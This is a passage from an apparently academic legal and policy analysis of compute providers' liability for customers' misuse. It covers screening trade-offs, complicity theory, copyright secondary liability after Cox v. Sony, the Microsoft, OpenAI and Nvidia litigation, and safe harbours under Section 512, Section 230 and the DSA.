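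Lichtman and Posner would also be reluctant to excuse suppliers that deliberately avoid knowing what their customers do. Their example is a taxi company that makes every cab a separate corporation so that it can deny having control. A compute provider might similarly encrypt everything so that it can claim ignorance. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption also protects customers' legitimate secrets. Lichtman and Posner accept that privacy can outweigh control. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by monitoring calls, but they don't think it should have to.

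### How many innocent customers would be refused?

The usual objection to liability is that it will make providers turn away too many customers. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are dangerous. If its screening catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it refuses 8 dangerous customers and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 7 per cent of those it refuses are dangerous. These figures are invented, but false alarms typically outnumber correct ones in a search for something rare.

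Whether the screening is worthwhile depends on a comparison:

dangerous customers stopped × harm each would have done > innocent customers refused × cost of each refusal + cost of screening

Say that screening costs $20 per customer and that a refusal costs an innocent customer $5,000 in delay and lost work. The total is $700,000, so each of the 8 dangerous customers would have to cause more than $87,500 of harm for the screening to pay off. Changing one or two assumptions moves this break-even point a long way:

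| What changes | Dangerous customers stopped | Total cost | Break-even harm per dangerous customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | $700,000 | $87,500 |
| A refusal costs an innocent customer $50,000 | 8 | $5.2 million | $650,000 |
| Nine in ten dangerous customers succeed elsewhere | 0.8 | $700,000 | $875,000 |
| As above, but innocent customers also find another provider and lose only $500 | 0.8 | $250,000 | $312,500 |
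| A $500 human review clears 90 of the 100 innocent customers and none of the dangerous ones | 8 | $304,000 | $38,000 |

Screening is worthwhile in every row if a dangerous customer would do $10 million of harm, and in none if the harm is $20,000. The last row uses optimistic assumptions about the reviewers, but it suggests that a second look may be worth more than a slightly better detector.

But a liable provider won't make this comparison, because it doesn't bear the innocent customers' losses. Suppose it makes $100 profit on a job, and a flagged customer has a 7.4 per cent chance of doing $10,000 of harm. The provider's expected liability is $740, which exceeds its profit, so it refuses the job. Refusing costs innocent customers $4,630 on average, far more than the $740 of expected harm avoided. Hamdani made this kind of argument about internet service providers in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*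 (2002).

Lichtman and Posner answer that the provider could charge risky customers more. An innocent customer who stands to lose $5,000 would rather pay an extra $740 than go without. They think the real difficulty is that some customers' work benefits people who don't pay for it. A student training a free translation model for a minority language, for example, may not have $740. They would subsidise such customers rather than excuse the supplier, much as a city might give restaurants tax breaks but still inspect their kitchens. Research credits already work as such a subsidy.

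This works only if the provider can estimate the risk. A provider that has no idea whether the possible harm is $10,000 or $10 million can't set a price, and will probably turn the customer away. Lichtman and Posner reply that viruses also drive people off the internet, so exempting providers from liability would exclude users too. That reply is weaker for compute, where most victims aren't the provider's customers.

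Collateral censorship occurs when a company suppresses a customer's lawful speech because it fears liability for it. The term comes from debates about websites that delete users' posts as soon as anyone complains. A compute provider that refuses a customer blocks a tool rather than a message, but the effect may be similar for someone who wants to publish a model. Researchers who study how safeguards fail would be especially likely to be refused, because their training jobs look much like Case 1.

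Huang describes banks that left Caribbean countries altogether rather than risk penalties for money laundering. Huang notes that competition can make this worse, because each bank has a reason to be slightly stricter than its rivals so that criminals use the rivals instead. All the banks can then end up stricter than is useful. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises Kraakman's approach for concentrating on misconduct and paying little attention to the rights of people seeking access. Requiring gatekeepers to give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals would partly address this criticism.

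Spier and Van Loo (2025) dispute that liability inevitably has these chilling effects. They argue that courts and legislators relied on outdated economics when they shielded online platforms, overlooking the money platforms make from bad actors and the feasibility of automated monitoring. Compute providers also make money from bad actors, but monitoring is less feasible for them because they usually can't read their customers' code, while a platform can read its users' posts.

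Under strict liability, a provider pays whenever a customer does harm, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless. A negligence standard therefore lets a provider that has made reasonable checks accept an unusual customer without fear of liability. Huang favours moving towards negligence where gatekeeping hurts outsiders. But somebody has to decide what counts as a reasonable check, and critics of the rules for financial gatekeepers say firms spend too much on building a legal defence and too little on finding fraud.

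### Would developers become careless, and would big providers benefit?

If the provider pays for the harm, the developer might take less care. Lichtman and Posner considered a similar worry, that internet users would stop installing antivirus software. They would keep everyone liable and divide the damages according to fault. A provider could also require precautions in its contract, which should work for a developer with money. A developer without money already has little to fear from a lawsuit, so making the provider liable hardly reduces the developer's incentive to take care.

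Dividing the damages is difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of an AI system, including the compute it runs on, should be liable for failures in that layer. By that standard, a provider would presumably be liable if thieves stole model weights through a flaw in its security, but not if a customer used its properly working chips to build something dangerous. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would shift liability from the original developer towards the people who removed a model's safeguards or used the altered version.

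It also discusses funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault. The US vaccine fund, financed by a tax on each dose, makes about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on chip-hours could finance a similar fund for AI. This would help people who can't prove their case, but a provider that paid the same levy whatever its customers did would have no extra reason to check them.

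Compliance also takes a larger share of a small provider's revenue. A $2 million compliance team would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a cloud provider that earns $10 million a year, and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their proposals cover only the largest jobs. If small providers were exempt, the customer in Case 1 would go to one of them. Large providers that build their own models, or own shares in a developer, could use the rules as an excuse to refuse to serve a competitor. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in using companies to help overstretched regulators but warns that a badly designed scheme would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

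Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to show. Lichtman and Posner regard supplier liability as the law's normal response when it can't reach the wrongdoer, so they place the burden on those who favour immunity. For compute, there is hardly any evidence on how many customers are dangerous or how well screening finds them, so whichever side bears the burden will probably lose.

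### When is a supplier complicit?

The discussion so far concerns what would prevent harm without imposing too great a burden. Who is to blame is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as complicity, meaning contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit if they contribute voluntarily and know, or should know, that they are contributing to a wrong. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for their own act, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. People can be complicit without sharing that purpose, though sharing it makes their complicity worse.

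Knowledge matters most in Case 1. The small GPU cloud provider knows that a few of its 10,000 customers are probably dangerous, much as any shop that sells knives does about its own customers. Knowing that a particular customer plans to publish a harmful model is much more serious. "Should have known" is meant to cover the cases in between, where a provider ignores a warning or avoids asking because it doesn't want to know the answer.

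The size of a contribution is harder to measure. In Case 1, counting operations would wrongly put most of the blame on the original developer's compute provider, because it supplied nearly all the computing behind the altered model. The small cloud helped to remove the safeguards that the original model had.

Suppliers often say that the customer would have gone to somebody else. This made a tenfold difference to whether refusing customers was worthwhile in the screening example, but it has much less effect on blame. Lepora and Goodin think a helper can be to blame if their help might have been essential, even if other help was available. Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that each airman in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 was accountable for the destruction because each intentionally took part in a joint attack, even though so many aircraft took part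 that no single airman made a noticeable difference. His argument applies more naturally to close partners than to a GPU cloud that rents chips to a stranger, because the cloud isn't taking part in anything jointly.

Amazon and Anthropic share the goal of building capable models and selling access to them, but that doesn't mean Amazon shares the purpose of any wrong Anthropic might commit in pursuing it. If Anthropic used pirated books without telling Amazon, their common goal would be a weak reason to blame Amazon. It would be a stronger reason if Amazon knew about the books and helped speed up the training anyway.

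Lepora and Goodin's discussion of aid agencies is more useful for judging the university grant. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, agencies fed refugees in camps that were partly controlled by the people who had organised the killing. The agencies didn't share the killers' aims, but they knew that some of the food was keeping the killers in power. Lepora and Goodin hold that such help can be complicit and still be the right thing to give, if it does enough good. A committee that grants computing time for an open-weight model likewise knows that strangers might misuse the model, and may reasonably decide that the research is worth the risk.

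Thompson (2016), in *Beyond Gatekeeping*, argues that debates about internet intermediaries' liability should not focus on the outcomes of their decisions. By this reasoning, two committees that weigh similar proposals with equal care would deserve the same judgement, even if someone later misuses only one of the resulting models.

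## Is a provider liable when a customer trains on copyrighted work without permission?

For more than a century, US courts have decided when someone who supplies equipment or a service is liable for a customer's copyright infringement. The defendants have included a film company, a maker of video recorders, file-sharing firms and an internet provider. A group of authors is now asking a federal judge in New York to apply the rules from these cases to Microsoft, which built the supercomputers OpenAI used to train its models.

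In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the rules on when a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement, and a company that only rents out chips now faces little risk of liability. The risk is higher if the company also supplies pirated data or tools for getting it, or if it controls what the customer does and profits directly from the infringement.

Copyright owners pursue suppliers partly because the damages can be more than a customer could pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), an owner who wins can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Books3, a dataset of pirated books that several developers have used, holds about 196,640 titles. If every title qualified, the minimum award would be $147 million. Many wouldn't,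 because the owner must have registered the work in time, but even a small fraction of that sum would be far more than a customer who spent $600 renting eight chips for a day could pay.

### Has anyone infringed?

A provider can be secondarily liable only if somebody else infringed directly, so the copyright owner must first prove direct infringement. Training involves copying, because the developer downloads the works, cleans and stores them, and loads them into the chips' memory in batches. OpenAI and Microsoft don't dispute this, according to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary* (2026). If the developer rents its hardware, many of these copies are on the provider's disks.

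To decide whether a provider is a direct infringer, US courts usually ask who caused the copying. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that when a cable company's customers recorded television programmes on the company's servers, the customers made the copies, not the company. By the same reasoning, a customer who uploads a folder of books to a rented cluster and starts a training job is the one copying them. This argument would be weaker if the provider chose or supplied the books.

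The customer may then have a defence, because US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. If the training was fair use, it did not infringe copyright, and the provider is not liable for it. Microsoft (2026) argues this first in its motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the authors' case without a trial. It contends that training a large language model is fair use as a matter of law, and that this defeats every claim against it.

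In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books without permission was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm, but he warned that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be unlawful because the resulting models can flood the market with competing works.

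*Bartz* matters to compute providers because it treats downloading and training as separate acts. Suppose a developer downloads pirated books to its own computers, then rents chips to train a model on them. If a court holds that the downloading infringed copyright but the training did not, the provider of the chips had no part in the infringement. The provider is harder to separate from the infringement if the developer downloaded the books straight to storage rented from that provider.

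The OpenAI case may depend on how the models affect the market. Microsoft told the court on 23 November that print sales of 125 of the authors' books had fallen more slowly after ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot appeared than before, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). The authors' expert found 437 passages that the models had reproduced word for word, from 43 of 212 books, while Copilot's logs contained no such passages from 202 titles. The sales figures can't show what would have happened without the models, and they don't directly address the concern about a flood of new books. This evidence all concerns the finished models and the products built on them, but it could decide whether Microsoft is liable for supplying the computing power.

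### From video recorders to file sharing

The Supreme Court first held a supplier liable for contributory infringement in 1911. The Kalem Company had filmed *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the prints to cinemas, which infringed the copyright by showing them. The Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised the films for that use. It added that a seller is not liable for merely knowing or suspecting that a buyer will break the law.

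In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. Some owners made copies they had no right to make, while others recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods that buyers might use to infringe. It held that selling the recorder to the public was not contributory infringement, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Neither side had to prove how common each use was, so Sony didn't have to show that most owners obeyed the law.

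Grokster and StreamCast distributed free software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. The software also had lawful uses, but a statistician working for the film studios estimated that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a jury could find the companies liable for encouraging infringement. They had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier service that the courts had shut down, and their advertising income rose as people used the software more. They had also made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, though the Court noted that this would not have been enough without the other evidence.

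Lower courts meanwhile applied a broader rule, called material contribution. In a 2011 ruling against the file-sharing company LimeWire, a New York judge explained that someone who knew or should have known about infringement could be liable for supplying "machinery or goods" that made it easier. Chips are machinery, so this was the obvious rule to use against a compute provider that knew what its customer was doing.

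### What the Supreme Court changed in *Cox*

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony's music company and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing copyrighted songs and traces them to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent warnings and suspended some connections, and it could close an account after 13 notices. In that period, Cox closed only 32 accounts for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement MarkMonitor identified.

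A jury held Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. An appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement because it had kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. An owner can prove that intent in two ways:

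- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did with its marketing.
- **A service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor offered a service designed for it. It had told its subscribers not to infringe, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider isn't liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it, however many notices it receives.

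Under *Cox*, a GPU cloud can keep renting chips to a customer without becoming liable for contributory infringement, even after a publisher sends it proof that the customer is training on 5,000 pirated novels. The cloud isn't liable because it didn't suggest using the novels and its chips have many lawful uses. It might lose a safe harbour by ignoring the publisher's letter, but Thomas pointed out that lacking a safe harbour doesn't by itself make a company liable.

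Thomas described Cox as providing a service "to the general public", so a copyright owner might argue that the ruling leaves open whether a provider is liable when it works closely with one developer, such as by building it a cluster. That argument has a serious weakness, because Thomas stated the test for providers in general and said that intent can be shown "only" in those two ways.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited contributory liability too narrowly. She read the Betamax and Grokster decisions as giving two examples of such liability and leaving room for others from general tort law, such as aiding and abetting. She would have asked whether Cox intended to help its subscribers infringe, and she concluded that the copyright owners couldn't prove that it did.

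Sotomayor illustrated the majority's rule with a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off for years of piracy. The provider can sign him up without risking liability. The rule would also protect a GPU cloud that accepted a developer who said its last provider had closed its account for training on pirated books. Under Sotomayor's approach, a court could at least consider whether the cloud's knowledge was specific enough to show that it intended to help the developer infringe.

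She also objected that Congress had offered internet providers legal protection in return for dealing with repeat infringers, and that they now had no reason to accept the offer. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could respond by adding a rule on material contribution to the Copyright Act. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), predicts that copyright owners will ask for new legislation, but expresses doubt that Congress can find a version that satisfies the major interest groups.

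### Vicarious liability doesn't require knowledge

*Cox* did not change the rule for vicarious liability, another kind of secondary liability. A defendant is vicariously liable if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Courts have used this rule against the owners of venues where musicians played songs without permission. The owner controls the stage and sells the tickets, so it doesn't matter whether the owner knew which songs the band would play.

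The music companies also won on this ground at trial, but the appeals court reversed because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online, so it didn't profit directly from infringement. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case.

A GPU cloud charges the same hourly price whether the customer trains on licensed or pirated books. But a copyright owner could argue that pirated books make the job longer, so the provider earns more. The computing needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if pirated books make up 3 per cent of the text, about 3 per cent of the bill pays for processing them. On the $192 million run described earlier, that would be nearly $6 million. A court might accept this as a direct financial interest, or it might require evidence that the infringement was what courts often call a "draw", meaning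 that customers chose the provider because it let them infringe.

Judges also disagree about how much control is enough. The Authors Guild relies on a 2009 ruling against Usenet.com, a company that gave subscribers access to online discussion groups full of pirated music. The judge treated the ability to block infringers "for any reason whatsoever" as evidence of control. Nearly every compute provider can close a customer's account, so this reading would cover most of the industry. Under a stricter reading, a provider would have control only if it could recognise the infringement and stop it in practice. A provider that can't open its customers' files would then have a good argument that it lacks control.

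Either way, the rule gives providers an incentive to control customers less. A provider that reserves the right to inspect training data and veto datasets creates evidence against itself, while one that sells customers encrypted machines and promises never to inspect their data is safer, at least on the stricter reading. Lichtman and Posner wanted supplier liability to do nearly the opposite, by making suppliers use the control they have.

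### Did Microsoft's supercomputer contribute to infringement?

The lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft are the closest test of Case 2, in which a provider builds a cluster for a leading AI company. Judge Sidney Stein is handling them together in New York. The plaintiffs include newspapers such as the *New York Times*, book authors, and the Authors Guild.

Microsoft says that OpenAI had the data and engineers but lacked the computing power to train ever more complex models, which makes Microsoft's contribution sound essential. From 2019, Microsoft supplied that power along with capital. In May 2020, it announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. The Authors Guild says Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion under three agreements signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

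The authors say that OpenAI employees downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, in late 2018, before Microsoft's investment, and downloaded more after it. OpenAI used the books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. The authors originally claimed that Microsoft had "materially contributed" by funding OpenAI and by designing and maintaining a "bespoke" supercomputer for it, and that Microsoft knew or had reason to know about the infringement. This was a standard material-contribution claim, a kind that *Cox* abolished while the case was under way.

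The newspapers dropped their claims of material contribution to infringement by ChatGPT's users and asked to add claims that Microsoft had induced infringement and had provided a service tailored to it. The New York Times argued in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) that it had good cause to change its complaint. Judge Stein refused the request on 6 August, finding that the newspapers had not shown good cause for the changes "at this late stage", as quoted in MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026).

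Stein's order did not decide whether the two claims were right, so it was not a victory for compute providers in general. He reasoned that *Cox* had not created either claim, so the newspapers could have made both from the start. Allowing them at that stage would have meant collecting new evidence about what Microsoft intended and whether it had tailored its services to infringement. The newspapers then withdrew their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft.

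The book authors refused to withdraw their claim. They said they had already described a tailored service in their complaint, where they called the supercomputer "bespoke", "specialized" and "tailored". On 4 September Microsoft (2026) asked Stein to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had tailored the machine to training language models, not to infringing copyright. It pointed out that the authors accuse OpenAI in their complaint of failing to train on licensed or public domain books. OpenAI could have done that on the same machine, so the machine had a substantial lawful use.

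This argument fits the wording of *Cox* well. If it were wrong, an architect who designed a warehouse for one bookseller might be liable if the bookseller filled it with counterfeits. Custom design shows that the supplier knew the customer well and wanted the project to succeed, but it doesn't show that the project had no lawful purpose.

Besides custom design, the authors suing Microsoft allege that its engineers would have learned about the pirated books through their technical work and that Microsoft continued to help afterwards. Microsoft replies that helping a customer after learning of infringement is no different from material contribution, and that nothing in the complaint suggests it urged OpenAI to infringe. Such knowledge would make Microsoft considerably more blameworthy on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, but after *Cox* it doesn't establish contributory liability unless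 the authors can also show that Microsoft encouraged the infringement.

### The claims that don't depend on *Cox*

The authors now rely more on vicarious liability. In their September motion they asked Stein to hold Microsoft vicariously liable without a trial, but they wrote in a footnote that the contributory claim depended on disputed facts and had to wait. They argue that Microsoft's agreements gave it the right to supervise OpenAI and a direct financial interest in the result. The public version blacks out the relevant terms, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

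Microsoft differs from Cox at least in its financial interest, because it owns part of OpenAI and sells products built on OpenAI's models. The authors suing Microsoft still have to connect that income to the infringement. Customers may buy Copilot because the model is good, and the parties could dispute at length how much of its quality comes from pirated books.

Whether a provider had control over a customer's copying depends largely on when it gained its powers over the customer. According to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026), Microsoft argued in October that it downloaded nothing itself and can't be directly or vicariously liable for OpenAI's downloads. It added that OpenAI trained only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on data from pirate libraries, and that Microsoft gained a contractual right to demand retraining only later. A right acquired after a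 model is finished couldn't have prevented the copying that went into it. But Microsoft may have had other powers earlier, such as the ability to withhold the supercomputer, and the broad reading of control would include those.

The authors answered Microsoft's fair-use motion the next day in a heavily redacted, 49-page brief. PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their case. They argue that Microsoft is vicariously and contributorily liable, and they also accuse it of giving OpenAI copies of their books in return for something valuable. That would be direct infringement, for which they wouldn't need to prove control, inducement or tailoring. They say the court should judge this exchange separately from training, because handing over a complete, unchanged book doesn't transform it.

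If the accusation is correct, Microsoft could be liable as a supplier of data even if it isn't liable as a supplier of computing power. The authors also point to Microsoft's statements to shareholders in 2024 and 2025 that it doesn't train on data from websites on a US government list of notorious piracy markets, which has long included LibGen. Those statements are about Microsoft's own training, so they are better evidence of its attitude to pirate libraries than of what it knew about OpenAI's data in 2019 or 2020.

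By 24 November the two sides had nearly finished their written arguments on fair use, according to Entangled Text. No ruling on Microsoft's liability had been reported by early December. Stein could avoid the questions about compute by deciding that OpenAI's copying was fair use. He could instead dismiss the contributory claim and send the vicarious one to a jury, which would leave cloud companies with a narrower but less predictable risk.

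### Nvidia's scripts and Twitter's ignored notices

Two California rulings since *Cox* show where contributory claims may survive. Both came early in the case, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win.

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided on 5 May 2026, authors sued Nvidia over its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. They say the toolkit included scripts that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile included Books3. Nvidia compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service because customers could use the framework for all kinds of lawful work.

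The judge agreed with the authors that the relevant service was the scripts, which could count as tailored to infringement because they allegedly had no purpose except to speed it up. He also allowed the inducement claim. As Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains, Nvidia argued that the authors had to show it had advertised or promoted infringement, but the judge held that writing and distributing code to fetch the files could be encouragement enough. Nvidia had used The Pile to train its own models, which supported the claim that it knew what was in the dataset.

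The judge dismissed the vicarious liability claim but gave the authors a chance to rewrite it. Nvidia controlled its own tools, but the authors hadn't shown that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the pirated books, or that access to The Pile attracted customers. A cloud provider would find it harder to deny having control, because it can switch off the machines, while a company that only gives away software usually can't do anything once the customer has a copy.

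Nvidia will be able to contest the description of the scripts. The Pile combines 22 collections, including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, and Books3 is only about an eighth of it. Nvidia could argue that a script for downloading the whole dataset has many lawful uses. The authors could reply that the script always downloads the pirated books along with the rest. The outcome therefore largely depends on how narrowly a court defines "the service", because almost no cloud platform as a whole is tailored to infringement, but some single functions will be. The claim could also fail if customers' copying turned out to be fair use.

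Six days after *Cox*, the judge in *Grecco v. Twitter* let a photographer's company proceed with its copyright claims. The company said it had sent more than 100 notices identifying its pictures on Twitter (now X) and that Twitter had ignored them all. In a footnote, the judge distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) concludes that *Cox* doesn't protect deliberate blindness to specific infringement, at least for now.

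That is a weak basis for holding a compute provider liable. Cox received more than 1,600 times as many notices, and the Supreme Court's rule doesn't depend on how hard Cox tried to stop infringement. Justice Sotomayor complained that the ruling left Cox free to stop sending warnings altogether. Twitter also displays users' pictures to the public itself, whereas a GPU cloud supplies equipment that customers use in private. Still, a provider that receives a detailed complaint would be wise to forward it to the customer and keep a record. Evidence that Cox discouraged infringement helped it on inducement, and similar evidence would also distinguish the provider from Twitter.

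### Renting chips and supplying data

The rulings so far suggest different answers depending on what the provider contributes:

| What the provider does | Is it liable for contributory infringement? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips to anyone | Almost certainly not | It advertises them for training on pirated works |
| Builds a cluster for one developer | Probably not, but Stein hasn't ruled | Evidence that it encouraged the developer to infringe |
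| Keeps serving a customer after detailed complaints | Not under *Cox*, though *Grecco* leaves some doubt | Other courts follow *Grecco* |
| Supplies a script that downloads pirated books | Possibly, as in *Nazemian* | The script has substantial lawful uses |
| Gives the customer the pirated books | It may be liable for direct infringement instead | It has permission, or the copying is fair use |

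Chips can be used to train on licensed or pirated books alike, but someone who writes a script to fetch a particular dataset has chosen which works the customer will copy, and can find out what they are before releasing it. This distinction between chips and scripts fits what compute providers can see. A provider usually can't read the files a customer uploads, but it can always check the data and software it supplies itself.

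Many cloud companies both rent out computing power and offer datasets. AWS hosts a free copy of Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that developers often use for training. The archive contains a great deal of copyrighted text, but researchers also use it to study language and the web, so, like a video recorder, it has substantial lawful uses. Offering a ready-made training recipe that automatically downloads Books3, a collection of pirated books, would be much riskier. Providers can avoid most of this risk by checking the datasets they offer, which costs far less than checking every customer's data.

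The distinction also applies to the university grant in Case 4. A committee that awards free chip-hours doesn't induce infringement merely because the applicants mention a questionable dataset. It would come much closer to inducing infringement if it recommended the dataset or made its use a condition of the grant.

### Where the training takes place

Copyright law is territorial, so whether a copyright owner has a claim can depend on where the data centre is. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The first version Stability published was trained for about 150,000 chip-hours on AWS machines in the eastern United States, according to the model's documentation. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK.

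Getty continued with a different claim, secondary infringement, arguing that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK by making the model available there. Getty relied on the rules about importing and dealing in unlawful copies, not the separate rule about supplying the means to make them. In November 2025 the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal the following month.

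A week after the High Court's judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of memorised song lyrics. If other courts agree with Munich, a provider that runs a finished model may be making copies in the country where it runs it, even if the model was trained abroad. On the High Court's view, a developer can train a model in a country with permissive rules and use it elsewhere with much less risk.

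That gives customers a reason to choose a data centre by its country's copyright law as well as by price. The chips Tencent rents in Case 3 are in Japan, which since 2019 has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. If Tencent trains a model there, the provider may be safe because Tencent's copying may be lawful. In the United States, the same provider would be safe from contributory claims because of *Cox*.

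## Do the safe harbours for online intermediaries cover compute?

After *Cox*, a US compute provider hardly needs a safe harbour against contributory copyright claims. It may still want one against vicarious copyright claims, non-copyright claims, and claims in Europe. But lawmakers wrote the main safe harbours for companies that store, transmit or display other people's material. Storing a customer's dataset or model weights fits that description well, but running the customer's training on the provider's chips fits it badly.

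Three safe harbour laws matter most. Section 512, enacted as part of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, deals only with copyright. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 deals with many other civil claims. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 has a single hosting exemption, Article 6, for nearly all kinds of illegal content.

| | Section 512(c), US | Section 230, US | Article 6, EU |
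|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Online services that store material for users | Services that give multiple users access to a server | Services that store information at a customer's request |
| What does it block? | Damages for copyright infringement | Claims that treat the provider as the publisher of someone else's information | Liability for the stored information under most areas of law |
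| Main conditions | Remove material after a notice or on learning of infringement; close repeat infringers' accounts; register an agent for notices; don't profit directly from infringement it can control | None | Stay neutral; remove illegal content on learning of it |
| What does it leave out? | Some court orders | Federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy, some sex-trafficking claims | Court orders, customers the provider controls, some consumer claims, data protection |

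### Is training a kind of storage?

Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* has separate safe harbours for transmitting, caching, storing and linking to material. A provider has to qualify for each one separately, so it can be protected for storing a dataset but not for processing it on its chips.

The storage rule blocks damages for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A customer who uploads pirated books to rented disks has clearly directed the storage. As the law firm Proskauer points out, the provider has to prove that a user did so. Authors allege that Microsoft gave books to OpenAI. If it did, it would struggle to prove that a user directed the storage of those books.

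A provider could argue that the safe harbour extends to the copies its chips make during training, but the copyright owner would probably have the better argument. In the provider's favour, one of the conditions mentions knowledge of "an activity using the material on the system", which suggests that Congress expected users to do more with their files than store them. Courts have also extended the rule to some automatic processing, such as converting uploaded videos so that other people can play them. But that processing gives people access to the stored video, whereas training uses a book to make something else. A compute provider also earns most of its money from its chips rather than from storage.

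The other conditions also suit a video site better than a GPU cloud. A valid notice must identify the copyrighted work and give the provider enough information to find the infringing material. Authors can search a video site for copies of their work, but not a customer's rented disks. To write a useful notice, they would probably need a leak, a lawsuit or the developer's own description of its data.

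The provider also loses protection if it knows about infringement, or about facts that make it obvious ("red flag" knowledge), and doesn't act quickly. According to a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, courts have required knowledge of specific infringing activity because a broader rule would force providers to search for infringement. Knowing that some customers probably train on pirated books isn't enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* also notes that courts leave monitoring to copyright holders.

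To qualify for the safe harbour, a provider must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances" and must carry it out reasonably. Cox lost its safe harbour in 2018 because it hadn't reasonably carried out its policy. A cloud provider that rents compute by the hour could easily adopt such a policy, but it would achieve little if a banned customer could return with a new email address and card.

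If a university runs the service itself and a lecturer or employed graduate student stores infringing material on it for research, the law doesn't treat that person's knowledge as the university's. To qualify, the university must have received no more than two valid notices about that person in three years and must inform its users about copyright. This rule could help a university that runs its own cluster, but it wouldn't help a company that gave the same researcher free credits.

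A court can order even a provider that meets every condition to close a named customer's account or block access to particular material. The judge has to consider the burden on the provider, the likely harm to the copyright owner and whether something less drastic would work.

### Who published the model?

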